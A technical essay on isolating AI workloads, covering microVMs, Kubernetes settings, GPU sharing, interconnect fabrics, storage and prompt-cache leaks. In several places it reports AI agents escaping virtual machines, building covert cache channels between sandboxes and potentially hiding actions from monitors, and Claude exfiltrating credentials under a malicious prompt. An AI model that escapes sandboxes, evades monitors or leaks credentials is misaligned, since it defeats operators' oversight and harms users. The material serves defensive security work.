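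Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Cowork's virtual machine. Two operate outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained full control of the guest. The other four depend on the guest, and Anthropic kept them simple because the outer two provide most of the isolation. Reviewers can divide the mechanisms in any microVM design the same way. A firewall rule inside the guest helps against ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who controls the guest kernel can remove it. Putting the rule on the host or a separate network device keeps it in force against that attacker.

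Anthropic has found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor dependable across its products, but OpenAI found flaws in such software when it searched for them.

### Virtual-machine escapes in OpenAI's tests

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it had assigned to attack copies of its own infrastructure had escaped from hardened virtual machines. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the agents exploited a series of bugs in microVM software. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. gVisor and Kata Containers are the common alternatives to a plain container, so whichever one an operator chooses still has to be patched.

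Public records support only part of this account. Diario TI links OpenAI's work to a security notice that Kata Containers published in February 2026. The flaw let a user inside a container run code with full privileges in the guest virtual machine. According to the notice, the flaw is not known to endanger the host or other containers. The flaw is therefore not evidence of a complete escape, although it would have disabled any restriction that the guest enforced.

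OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws its agents found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This is the company's own account, but other operators can install the open-source fixes.

A microVM complicates patching because the operator has to update the guest kernel and the virtual machine monitor as well as the host. When sandboxes last for one session, each new one can start with the updated guest kernel. A host takes longer because the orchestration layer has to stop sending it new work, wait for its current sessions to end or move them elsewhere, and then restart it. An operator should know how long this takes for the whole fleet. The flaw in OpenAI's Linux machine was already public when the company's agents used it in July, so the delay between disclosure and the last restart was part of the exposure.

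### Kubernetes settings that can undo a sandbox

Even a perfect microVM offers little protection if code inside it can request a new container with host access from the orchestration layer. Marchand and colleagues found in a benchmark that frontier models can exploit known weaknesses in containers and orchestration software. Many such weaknesses are ordinary configuration mistakes, which an operator can find by checking a short list of components.

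| Component | Safe setting | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| API server | Sandboxes have no network route to it | A connection from a sandbox gets any reply, even a refusal |
| Kubelet on each node | It rejects anonymous requests and checks each caller's permissions | It answers a request that carries no credential |
| Service-account tokens | Pods that do not call the API server have no token; other pods get short-lived ones | A token file exists inside a sandbox |
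| Roles | Each role covers one namespace and is read-only unless the task requires more | An agent's account can read secrets, edit roles or open a shell in another pod |
| Admission rules | They reject unsafe pods and changes, including when a rule cannot run | A privileged test pod starts, or a rule only records violations |
| Secrets | They stay outside the sandbox | Credentials appear in its files, settings or image |
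| Cloud metadata service | Sandboxes cannot reach it | A request from a sandbox returns the host's credentials |

Podala Narasimha's gateway keeps agents away from the API server, which is the central interface. He recommends blocking all network traffic to and from agents and sandboxes except for specific permitted connections. If the server refuses a request from a sandbox, the refusal still shows that a route exists, and a stolen credential or a flaw in the server would be enough to exploit it.

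**The kubelet** starts and stops containers on its own machine, or node. It must check credentials itself, because standard Kubernetes network policies always permit traffic between a pod and the node it runs on. Kubernetes's restricted Pod Security Standard bars pods from running with full privileges, joining the host's namespaces or mounting the host's files, which Podala Narasimha calls the most direct routes from a compromised pod to its node.

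**Service-account tokens** are credentials that let programs identify themselves to the Kubernetes API server. Kubernetes puts one in every pod by default, even if the program never needs it. Podala Narasimha advises turning this off for all sandboxes. Programs that do need a token should each have their own account, and the token should expire quickly and work with only one service. If an attacker steals a token, the operator can tell which program it came from, and the token soon stops working.

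**Roles** determine which operations an account may perform. Podala Narasimha excludes four permissions from agents' roles:

- Running commands in other pods, which gives the agent those pods' access.
- Reading secrets.
- Creating tokens for service accounts.
- Changing roles.

In Kubernetes, anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can usually attach the namespace's secrets to it or run it under another service account there. A role that looks limited to starting jobs may therefore give access to every credential in the namespace.

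**Admission rules** inspect the content of a change before the API server accepts it, which roles cannot do. An agent with permission to increase a service from three copies to five can also shut it down by reducing it to zero. Podala Narasimha gives an example of a rule that stops agents from reducing services to zero, deleting them, or changing those in the namespaces that contain the cluster's control software or the agents themselves. If Kubernetes cannot evaluate the rule, it refuses the request.

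The example rule applies only to requests from the agents' own accounts, which can leave gaps. In Podala Narasimha's wider design, agents send their requests through tool servers, so the rule must also cover those servers' accounts. He also suggests that an agent could act as the user who requested the work, so that it cannot exceed that user's permissions. Kubernetes then evaluates the request under the user's name, and a rule that matches an agent's name no longer applies. An operator who combines these measures should try a forbidden change by each route and confirm that the API server rejects it.

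Admission rules can also ensure that pods run in the intended sandbox. Operators select gVisor or Kata Containers with a setting in the pod's description. If someone leaves the setting out, Kubernetes normally starts the pod in an ordinary container without reporting an error. A rule that rejects such pods in the sandbox namespace prevents this. Podala Narasimha's example of a secure sandbox includes the setting, along with a read-only system disk, limits on memory and processor time, and an image fixed to an exact version.

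An agent that can reach **secrets**, such as passwords, access keys and other credentials, can be made to leak them. In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Claude sent cloud credentials from the machine to an outside address in 24 of 25 trials of the prompt. Defences in the model did not help because the instructions came from the user, whom the model was supposed to obey. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could reliably prevent this.

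Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's password store. For each session, the virtual machine gets a separate token with fewer permissions, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login. A Kubernetes operator can get a similar effect from the gateway design described earlier, in which tool servers hold the credentials. In both designs, the credentials are stored outside the sandbox, so an attacker who controls the sandbox cannot copy them from it.

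**The cloud metadata service** gives a rented machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials for other cloud services. Sandboxed code that obtains these credentials has the same permissions as the machine. Podala Narasimha recommends giving each program its own cloud identity, which limits its access and makes its actions easier to trace. The machine's own identity can then have very few permissions. Cloud providers handle traffic to the metadata service differently, so a general network rule that appears to block it may not, and the operator should test access from inside a sandbox.

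### Separate namespaces, nodes or clusters

The safe settings above limit what one workload can do to the cluster. An operator with several tenants must also decide how much of the cluster they will share. Kubernetes offers several arrangements:

| Arrangement | What tenants still share | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate namespaces | API server, nodes and their kernels, cluster-wide services | Teams that trust each other |
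| Separate node pools | API server and cluster-wide services | Teams in one organisation with different levels of risk |
| Virtual clusters on pooled nodes | The underlying cluster, its nodes and their kernels | Smaller customers, with gVisor or microVMs as well |
| Separate clusters | Management tools and cloud accounts, and perhaps physical machines | Larger customers and high-risk sandboxes |
| Separate clusters on dedicated hardware | Management tools and parts of the data-centre network | Tenants that may attack each other |

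Namespaces are cheap because all tenants use the same machines and control software. They also depend the most on correct settings, since a mistake in one cluster-wide role can expose every tenant.

Separate node pools reserve groups of machines for particular tenants, so different tenants' workloads no longer share a kernel. Kubernetes can mark a node so that it accepts only pods with a matching setting called a toleration. But whoever creates a pod can usually give it any toleration, so an admission rule has to stop tenants from claiming each other's nodes.

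CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, describes virtual clusters as a compromise. Each tenant gets its own API server, which runs as an ordinary program on a shared cluster and has its own roles and admission rules. Tenants can manage their own settings and cannot see each other's. Their workloads may still run on the same nodes, so the operator has to separate networks, storage and kernels by other means. A failure of the underlying cluster affects every tenant on it, so operators limit how many they place there.

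Separate clusters remove the shared API server and are easier to reason about, but they can leave one tenant's expensive accelerators idle while another tenant waits. CNCF says operators commonly offer two levels of service. Large or especially trusted customers get their own clusters, and sometimes their own hardware, while smaller or more cost-conscious customers get virtual clusters on shared machines.

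According to CNCF, the research firm SemiAnalysis rewards cloud providers in its ClusterMAX rating for giving each tenant its own Kubernetes cluster and flags those that put many tenants on one cluster. It also rewards isolation through data processing units, which are separate processors that can handle a host's network traffic. These units can enforce network rules outside the host's main processor, so an intruder who controls the host's kernel cannot simply switch the rules off.

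A rating is a useful starting point for someone renting machines, but they should also ask what the provider means by a separate cluster. A virtual cluster gives each tenant its own API server but may still run that tenant's workloads on the same kernel as a competitor's. The ratings concern providers that serve outside customers. A company whose teams trust each other may reasonably share clusters for ordinary work.

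The same company should still consider running its inference servers and its sandboxes in separate clusters. That way, if code in a sandbox takes over its cluster's control software, it should not also gain control of the inference servers.

### Tenants that share a processor

Separate virtual machines and clusters can still run on the same physical computer, and workloads can use the hardware they share to communicate. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, agents in separate microVMs exchanged secret test data through a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. They had no network connection or shared files. The agents also found covert channels through shared storage, competition for processor time and a shared store of security certificates.

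The cache channel needs a cooperating program on each side, so these results do not show that a sandbox can read whatever its neighbours hold. Tom's Hardware reports that in most of the tests OpenAI had told the agents where to look or how to communicate, and that most of the channels were slow and difficult to use. But slowness is not a dependable defence. In 2017, researchers demonstrated a cache channel between two Amazon virtual machines that was fast enough to carry a remote login session.

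The channel matters most between sandboxes with different network permissions. If an attacker controls the code in both, a sandbox that holds confidential documents can pass them to one that can contact the internet. Nothing crosses the network until the second sandbox sends the documents out.

OpenAI's response relied partly on monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company added checks for attempts by models to collaborate. These checks may catch agents that discuss a plan in their written reasoning, but ordinary malicious code leaves no such record. The Straits Times reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards,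 but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Patching cannot fully remove the channel either, because a shared cache is a normal part of the processor. Giving each sandbox its own processor cores may help, but cores in many server processors share part of their cache. Confidential VMs, which protect a workload's memory from the host's operator, still share the cache. The dependable remedy is to put the workloads on different physical machines. In a rented data centre, this means paying for dedicated hosts, since two Kubernetes nodes may be virtual machines on the same computer.

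Most operators cannot afford a separate computer for every sandbox, but they can group sandboxes by what each is allowed to do. Agents that work on the same task and already share files gain little from a hidden channel, so they can share a host. Sandboxes with confidential data and no network access should not share a host with sandboxes that can reach the internet. The orchestration layer can enforce this grouping with separate node pools on dedicated hosts, and the operator can monitor each group for unexpected cooperation.

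## Isolating accelerators and the links between them

Running inference servers and sandboxes on separate hosts keeps unreviewed code away from the weights. The inference server still depends on its GPUs, their driver, and the links between GPUs. It may share all of these with other tenants, and container settings give little control over them.

### How a container gets a GPU

A container has no GPU until software on the host provides one. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* describes how this works on NVIDIA hardware. Edera sells a competing design and writes as a critic, but the steps themselves are standard:

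1. A Kubernetes plug-in reports the GPUs on each node, and the orchestration layer places the pod on a node with a free one.
2. Before the container's program starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs on the host and adds device files to the container. Programs use these special files to send requests to a hardware driver.
3. The toolkit makes the host's driver libraries visible inside the container and sets control-group rules that let the container open the device files.
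4. The program calls a library, which sends requests through a device file to the driver in the host's kernel.
5. The driver sets the GPU to work. The GPU then reads and writes the host's memory by itself, which engineers call direct memory access, or DMA.

The libraries have only the container's privileges. The toolkit's set-up programs run on the host with elevated privileges, and the driver has the full privileges of the host's kernel. According to Edera, the driver accepts hundreds of kinds of request, and no public specification covers them. On newer GPUs such as the H100, a small processor on the chip runs firmware below the driver. NVIDIA signs this firmware but does not publish its source.

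The usual container defences help little here. Requests to the driver all use one system call, *ioctl*, and a seccomp filter can check a request's number but not its data. gVisor can support GPUs, but it forwards permitted requests to the host's driver, so the workload can still reach a flaw in how the driver handles them.

DMA has a separate control, the IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and the host's memory. It translates the addresses a device uses and blocks any outside the regions the kernel has assigned to that device. Some GPUs save time by storing recent translations. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) explains that such a GPU requests a translation from the IOMMU once and then uses the result directly. The host's protection therefore depends on the GPU using only the addresses it received.

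The IOMMU normally distinguishes between devices, but not between tenants who share a device. If two customers use the same GPU through the same driver, the IOMMU can stop the GPU from reading the host's private memory, but it can't identify which customer a request came from. Edera notes that, for the same reason, a compromised program might read or alter the network buffers of another tenant on its GPU.

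### Flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

The toolkit does a small job, but it has repeatedly let containers affect their hosts. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the best-known flaw after noticing that AI providers often ran several customers' programs on one GPU. Its researchers had planned to look for weaknesses in GPU sharing itself, but they switched to the toolkit when they saw how many possible ways out of a container it offered.

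| Flaw | Published | Severity out of 10 | What it exposed | Last affected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 26, 2024 | 9.0 | The host's files, then control of the host | 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2024-0133 | September 2024 | 3.4 | The ability to create empty files on the host | 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 12, 2025 | 8.3 | The host's files | 1.17.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 17, 2025 | 9.0 | The ability to run code with elevated permissions | 1.17.7 |
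| CVE-2026-24260 | July 1, 2026 | 8.5 | The ability to run code and gain further privileges | 1.19.0 |

CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) gives the score for the first flaw, and NIST's *CVE-2024-0133 Detail* covers the related, less severe one. Wiz reported the first flaw on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix 25 days later. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected over 35% of cloud environments. An attacker needed only to supply the image for a container, which many GPU services let their customers do.

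Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reported that this fix was incomplete. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), which NVIDIA supplied, describes a later fix. By default, the toolkit no longer places certain libraries from an image in the container's standard library folder. Operators can restore the old behaviour with one setting for programs that need it, but NVIDIA warns that this removes the protection, so a host running a patched version can still be vulnerable.

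Operators could also avoid the 2024 flaws and the February 2025 flaw by using the Container Device Interface, a newer way to describe devices to a container. But according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the July 2025 flaw did affect that interface in toolkit versions before 1.17.5. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit &lt; 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* lists another flaw, fixed in the same update, that let a specially made image tamper with data or cause an outage.

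Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives no practical remedy for the 2026 flaw except updating to version 1.19.1. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the Amazon Linux fix to July 20, so operators who relied on Amazon's package waited 19 days after the flaw became public.

These are ordinary software bugs. In three of the five in the table, an attacker can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Operators who run only their own reviewed images face less risk, because most of these attacks begin with a malicious image. For everyone else, Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier besides the container, such as a virtual machine.

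### Four ways to share or assign a GPU

**Time-slicing** lets several programs take turns on one GPU. Each program normally has its own range of GPU addresses, so it can't simply read another's data. However, the shared driver maintains this separation, and the hardware reserves no memory for any tenant. Edera says the tenants' data sits in one memory "with no boundary", which understates the role of the address ranges. Red Hat is more measured but similarly concludes that time-slicing suits development work and can't guarantee full isolation.

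Two related tools also share a GPU in software. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which combines the working states of several programs so they can run at the same time. HAMi, a CNCF-hosted project, limits how much memory and computing power each pod may use. Such limits stop a careless team from taking too much of a GPU, but they are a weak defence against a tenant who attacks the driver.

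**Hardware partitions** divide the chip itself. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) can split the company's recent data-centre GPUs into up to seven partitions. According to NVIDIA, each partition has its own path through the memory system, including its own memory controllers and section of the main cache. A program that fails in one partition should not disturb programs in the others. But containers that use these partitions still share the host's driver.

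Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that partitions made with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can share hardware. They tested the GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a processor and a GPU. The module counts how often the GPU uses each region of the host's memory and moves the busiest regions into the GPU's own memory. All MIG partitions draw on one pool of counters, and one driver handles the moves. Programs in different partitions used these shared counters and the driver to send each other about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate, or 15,500 with roughly 5%.

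The channel is fast enough to steal small secrets such as passwords, but at 8,500 bits per second it is a poor way to steal a model. Copying a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds, while copying 140 GB of model weights would take more than four years.

A spy program could also gather information about a neighbour without its cooperation. It identified, with 94% accuracy, which of ten GPU programs was running, and estimated the number of tokens a language model was processing with an average error of about five. NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak was coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection.

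Neither side claims that one partition could read another's memory, and the tests cover only one unusual module. MIG is still a reasonable choice for separating teams within one company. CNCF describes using MIG between hostile tenants as contested and recommends a whole GPU for each tenant as the cautious default.

**Virtual GPUs** let several virtual machines share one GPU, each with its own guest driver. On NVIDIA systems, a host program called the vGPU manager divides the GPU among them. A flaw in a guest driver stays within that guest, but the manager becomes a new target. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws on September 30, 2026, 98 of them in its GPU driver. HardverFokusz's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the most serious was in the Linux vGPU manager, with a severity score of 9.9.

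Another hardware feature, SR-IOV, lets one device appear to the host as several. Red Hat says that on AMD's Instinct GPUs, SR-IOV separates drivers more completely than MIG does, but with more overhead. SR-IOV also lets the IOMMU apply different memory limits to each virtual device.

**Whole-device passthrough** gives an entire GPU to one virtual machine. On Linux, the VFIO kernel feature reserves the device, and the hypervisor configures the IOMMU so that the GPU can reach only that virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine runs the GPU driver, so the host kernel no longer handles its GPU requests.

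| Method | Memory | GPU caches | Faults | Software that tenants share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate addresses, no reserved areas | Shared | Not separated | Host driver |
| MIG with containers | Reserved area for each partition | Main cache divided, some other hardware shared | Program faults separated, driver faults shared | Host driver and GPU firmware |
| Time-shared virtual GPUs | A share for each virtual machine | Shared | Guest driver faults separated, manager and device faults shared | vGPU manager and GPU firmware |
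| Whole-device passthrough | Whole GPU | Whole GPU | Mostly confined to one tenant | Hypervisor |

Passthrough wastes the most GPU capacity because a tenant who uses a tenth of a GPU still occupies all of it. An inference server running a large model may waste little, since the model needs whole GPUs anyway.

### When device memory must be cleared

A GPU's memory can hold weights, prompts and answers after the program that put them there has ended, so it must be cleared before a different tenant can read it. Edera warns that this clearing isn't guaranteed between allocations, though it cites no test or documentation. Operators should confirm that it happens for each combination of hardware and driver.

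The responsible component depends on who used the memory and who will use it next:

- **Two customers of one inference server:** the server has to prevent the leak. Such servers commonly reserve a large block of GPU memory once and reuse it for every request, so the driver never sees a change of customer.
- **Two programs on one host:** the driver has to clear the memory before the new program can read it.
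- **Two users of a MIG partition or virtual GPU:** the host's driver or vGPU manager has to clear it before reassigning the partition.
- **Two virtual machines that receive the whole GPU in turn:** the host's operator has to clear it. The previous tenant controlled the driver, so the operator can't rely on that driver to clean up.

Clearing GPU memory just before the next use is safer than clearing it only at the end of the last one, because a program can crash or a GPU can hang before the final clean-up runs. A device reset may not erase everything, so the operator should check the manufacturer's documentation and run a test. The operator can fill the GPU's memory with a known pattern from one virtual machine, shut that machine down, and then search for the pattern from a second one. CNCF's description of how operators retire a machine includes wiping the disks and resetting remote management,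 but not clearing GPU memory.

Smaller memories inside the chip need clearing too. In January 2024, Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast store that programs use during a computation, so one program could read what another had left there on the same GPU. The researchers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. They did not find the flaw in the NVIDIA GPUs they tested. At the time of disclosure, Apple had fixed its newest chips, and AMD planned an optional mode that would clear the memory between programs.

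The flaw is old, but it shows that testing only the main memory can miss a leak. The leak required both programs to use the same GPU, so giving each tenant a whole device would have prevented it for as long as the tenant kept that device.

### A model that needs two GPUs

Suppose a company wants to serve a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights take up 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB. This is 14 times the size of a 10 GB MIG partition and too large for one 80 GB GPU. Two such GPUs have 160 GB, which leaves 20 GB for everything else.

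Most of that 20 GB goes to the key-value cache, the intermediate results that the server keeps for each token of an active conversation. In a model with 80 layers, eight sets of keys and values per layer, and 128 two-byte numbers in each key or value, one token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. The 20 GB could therefore hold about 61,000 tokens across all users, or fewer because the software also uses some of the memory. A busy service may use four GPUs even though the weights fit on two.

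A common way to split the model across two GPUs is to put half of every layer on each. The GPUs then exchange partial results repeatedly for every token they process. Those results come from users' prompts, so someone who can read them may be able to recover some of the text, and altering them can change the model's answers. The link carries the same secrets as the GPUs, so by the membership test it belongs inside the boundary, along with any software that can reconfigure it.

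The company could avoid the link by storing each parameter in one byte. The weights would then need 70 GB and fit on a single 80 GB GPU, but only 10 GB would remain for conversations and the model might be less accurate. Alternatively, a single GPU with 192 GB of memory could hold the original version. Either option may be excessive for security alone, but it would remove a component that would otherwise need protection.

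### Shared and partitioned fabrics

A fabric is the network that connects accelerators. In a shared fabric, any GPU could send data to any other. A partitioned fabric divides the GPUs into groups and blocks traffic between them. Red Hat says that fabrics are shared by default, and that assigning each GPU to one tenant does not by itself partition the fabric.

A server with eight 80 GB GPUs that runs a separate copy of the model for each of four customers needs four fabric partitions of two GPUs each. The orchestration layer must also track which GPUs share a partition. If it gives one customer GPUs from two different partitions, they can't use the fast link between them, and a hurried administrator may open the partitions to restore it, which weakens the isolation between customers. Red Hat recommends labelling each GPU with its group and requiring the scheduler to take all of a workload's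 GPUs from one group.

On NVIDIA servers that connect their GPUs through NVLink switches, a program called Fabric Manager can set up the partitions. When several tenants share the switches, it has to run on the host or in a separate virtual machine that belongs to the operator. A tenant who can change Fabric Manager's settings can change which tenants' GPUs are connected to each other.

PCIe is the standard connection for devices inside a computer. Two devices below the same PCIe switch may be able to exchange data directly, bypassing the IOMMU. A feature called Access Control Services can force this traffic through the IOMMU. Linux puts devices that it can't separate into one IOMMU group, and an operator should assign every device in a group to the same tenant.

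Larger models run across several servers, so the fabric extends into the cluster's network. Many clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read and write memory without involving the operating system in each transfer. With NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA, the card reads and writes the GPU's memory directly. The IOMMU still limits which memory the devices can reach, but the data bypasses the host's firewall, Kubernetes network rules and kernel monitoring tools.

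The network itself therefore has to enforce the separation. According to CNCF, operators use partition keys on InfiniBand, a type of network common in GPU clusters, and virtual networks on Ethernet. Data processing units can also enforce this separation. On InfiniBand, a machine without the right key can't communicate with the machines in a partition.

Whoever runs the fabric's management software can change all of these groups, so the software needs the same protection as the orchestration layer. Do Son (2026), in *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark*, reports that in August 2026 NVIDIA patched multiple flaws in Unified Fabric Manager, its management software for InfiniBand networks. Tenants should have no network route to the management software, and sandboxes don't need to be on the RDMA network.

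### What remains after passthrough to a virtual machine

Giving each tenant a virtual machine with a whole GPU is the best common arrangement for tenants who may attack each other. A toolkit or driver flaw then gives an attacker control of only the tenant's own virtual machine, and the attacker needs another flaw to reach the host.

The virtual machine does not protect the workload from flaws in its own driver. An attacker who takes control of the inference server's container and then the guest kernel can reach the weights and every user's prompts, because they are in the same guest. Separating the tenants only keeps the damage from spreading to other tenants.

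The GPU stays in service after a virtual machine is deleted, and the next tenant receives the same chip, with its memory and firmware. A tenant who altered the firmware could affect everyone who used the GPU afterwards, so the operator has to verify the firmware and clear the memory before reassigning the device. The links between GPUs also need separate isolation, because a virtual machine does not control the NVLink switch or InfiniBand network, and passthrough may give the guest direct access to both.

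Passthrough lets the guest command a physical device that reads and writes memory on its own, which a plain microVM does not allow. The IOMMU has to restrict the device's memory access. If the IOMMU is off or its groups are wrong, the hypervisor's separation of memory does not stop the GPU. A microVM with passthrough also hides nothing from the host's operator; doing so requires confidential computing on both the processor and the GPU.

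Edera instead runs the NVIDIA driver in a small, separate virtual machine, so neither the host's kernel nor the tenant's contains it. The tenant's virtual machine sends GPU requests to the driver through a narrower interface. Although Edera has every reason to present its product well, it concedes that firmware attacks, RDMA traffic and side-channels in the chip remain, and that a compromised driver can still read its own tenant's data. All of these limits except side-channels apply equally to ordinary passthrough, where side-channels inside the GPU matter less because no other tenant is using the chip at the same time.

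## Separating storage, caches and shared services

Two workloads on separate virtual machines and GPUs are not isolated if both can write to the same folder. A running model depends on a large amount of stored data, or state, most of it outside the machine that computes its outputs. Some of this state, such as the weights, is valuable in itself. Other state, such as a folder of software packages, is worth little to a thief but can carry a message or a malicious file from one workload to another.

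### Readers, writers and lifetimes

The table gives a reasonable starting point for a company that trains, tests and serves its own models. A run is one training job, evaluation or agent session. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training.

| State | Who needs to read it | Who needs to write it | How long it should last | What can go wrong if workloads share it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
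| Released weights | Inference servers for that model | The release process | Until the model retires | One compromised server copies or alters a model that others serve |
| Checkpoints | The training job and its evaluations | The training job | Until a later checkpoint replaces them | One job resumes from weights that another job altered |
| Datasets | Training jobs | The data team | As long as anyone must reproduce the results | A run plants examples that later models learn from |
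| Evaluation answers | The grading program | The test's authors | As long as the test is in use | An agent copies the answers and the score becomes meaningless |
| Agent workspaces | One sandbox and its user | The same sandbox and user | One session | A customer receives another's documents or malicious files |
| Prompt caches | The inference server, for one tenant | The inference server | Minutes or hours | Response times reveal another tenant's text |
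| Package mirrors | Sandboxes that install software | A separate import job | Until the next approved version | Runs exchange messages or replace each other's software |
| Backups | Recovery staff | The backup service | A fixed period | A restore returns deleted data, perhaps to the wrong tenant |

Model-written code needs write access only to the workspace. Operators often grant more because a single shared folder is convenient, but each extra write permission can create another way for data to pass between runs.

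If a test's answers are stored beside its questions, a sandbox that can read its task may also be able to read the solution. The grading program should keep the answers on a separate machine and receive only the finished work from the sandbox.

Checkpoints are easy to lose track of because training produces so many. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of the research models involved by July 23. It then found another checkpoint from the same family, which it shut down on July 29. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. An operator who keeps a list of every copy can take these steps in hours.

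### Read-only mounts, separate keys and deletion

A mount makes a disk or folder visible to a machine. If the mount is read-only, programs can open the files but can't change them, which suits weights, datasets and packages. As with firewall rules, the restriction should be enforced outside the guest, by the storage server or the host. Programs that expect to write files next to their input can use a small private disk, which the operator deletes afterwards.

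*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) moves access decisions out of the agent's virtual machine. That machine cannot use a disk or network card on its own. It sends each file request to a second virtual machine, which checks the request against a list of paths that the agent may read or write and records the decision. The second machine also keeps the user's credentials and uses them only for approved requests. The researchers report that file-system performance fell by less than 15%, but they measured this on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware.

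Separate credentials and encryption keys limit what one compromised run can open. An operator can issue and withdraw them as follows:

1. When a run starts, the orchestration layer asks a credential service for a new credential.
2. The service issues one that names the run, the folders it may use, the operations it may perform and an expiry time.
3. A key service creates a new encryption key, and the storage system uses it for everything that the run writes.
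4. When the run ends, the credential service cancels the credential and the key service destroys the key.

If a hundred runs share one credential, anyone who steals it can reach the data of all hundred. The logs show the same name for every run, and the operator can't revoke the credential without interrupting them all.

Separate encryption keys do not make up for a shared credential. Many storage services decrypt a file for anyone whose credential permits the request, so encryption stops someone who copies the disk but not another run with permission to read the file. A separate key is most useful at the end of a run, when the key service can destroy it and make every encrypted copy of the workspace unreadable, including those in backups.

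Without that step, deleting a workspace often leaves data behind. If a workspace lasts one day and a nightly backup lasts 30, a customer's file can survive for 31 days after upload. The component that deletes workspaces should run outside the sandbox so that it still works after a crash, and it should also delete temporary files and caches. If an attack is suspected, the operator should preserve the evidence for investigators by moving it to storage that no workload can reach before destroying the key.

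### How a prompt cache reveals another tenant's text

When two prompts begin with the same text, an inference server can reuse the results already in its key-value cache for the second prompt and compute only the rest, so the response starts sooner. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) explains that if tenants share the cache, a tenant can tell from a faster response whether someone else has recently sent a given text.

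In a simple model, the wait for the first token of a response is *q* + (*n* − *m*)*c*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *m* is the number already in the cache, *c* is the time to process one token, and *q* is every other delay. A match saves *mc*. On a hypothetical server that needs 0.1 milliseconds per token, a match of 2,000 tokens saves 0.2 seconds, which is easy to notice, but a match of 20 tokens saves two milliseconds, which ordinary variation on a busy service could hide. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) similarly found that the strength of the leak depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware.

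The attacker can guess a prompt piece by piece. Suppose a company's prompts follow a known template with three unknown fields, each with 1,000 possible values. Guessing all three at once could take a billion attempts, but if each correct field produces a noticeable saving of its own, the attacker can find them one after another in at most 3,000. Many servers store the cache in blocks of several tokens, so in practice an attacker may have to guess a whole block before seeing any saving.

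*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three published attacks, PromptPeek, EarlyBird and InputSnatch, reconstructed victims' prompts with a 100% success rate. This shows that the leak can be reliable under the right conditions, but the chance of success against any given service may differ. *CacheSolidarity* criticises earlier work for treating all such leaks as equally exploitable. Even so, a busy server offers little protection, because an attacker can wait for a quiet hour.

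Delaying the fast responses does not stop an attacker from detecting cache matches, as *Where the Savings Go* shows. When the server skips work for one request, others in the queue also finish sooner, so the attacker can time those instead. The attack needs only a few ordinary accounts within their usage limits, but it works only if no other tenant's request arrives during a short window around the measurement.

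The reliable fix is to stop matches between tenants. An ordinary cache looks up stored results using a label computed from the tokens alone. *Governing the KV Cache* adds a secret value for each tenant to the calculation, so the same text produces a different label for each tenant and one tenant's guess can't match another's entry. When the researchers tested the parts of their design separately, the secret value was both necessary and sufficient.

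Separate caches use more memory. With the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, each token needs 327,680 bytes, so 2,000 tokens of instructions need about 0.66 GB. If 100 tenants use the same instructions, separate copies need about 66 GB, more than three times the space left on the two GPUs in that example. An operator can save most of this memory by keeping public instructions in a common cache and separating everything after them. *Governing the KV Cache* also finds that isolation can still allow some reuse between tenants.

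Other designs try to share more. *Mirage* (2026) describes SafeKV, which looks for private information in prompts and restricts reuse of the parts that contain it. This recovers some speed, but the detector can miss an unusual secret. *Governing the KV Cache* also proposes choosing how widely to share a cache based on the proportion of attackers among the tenants, with a tipping point of 31.6%. That may suit a theoretical model of a large population, but a single attacker can harm a tenant with confidential prompts.

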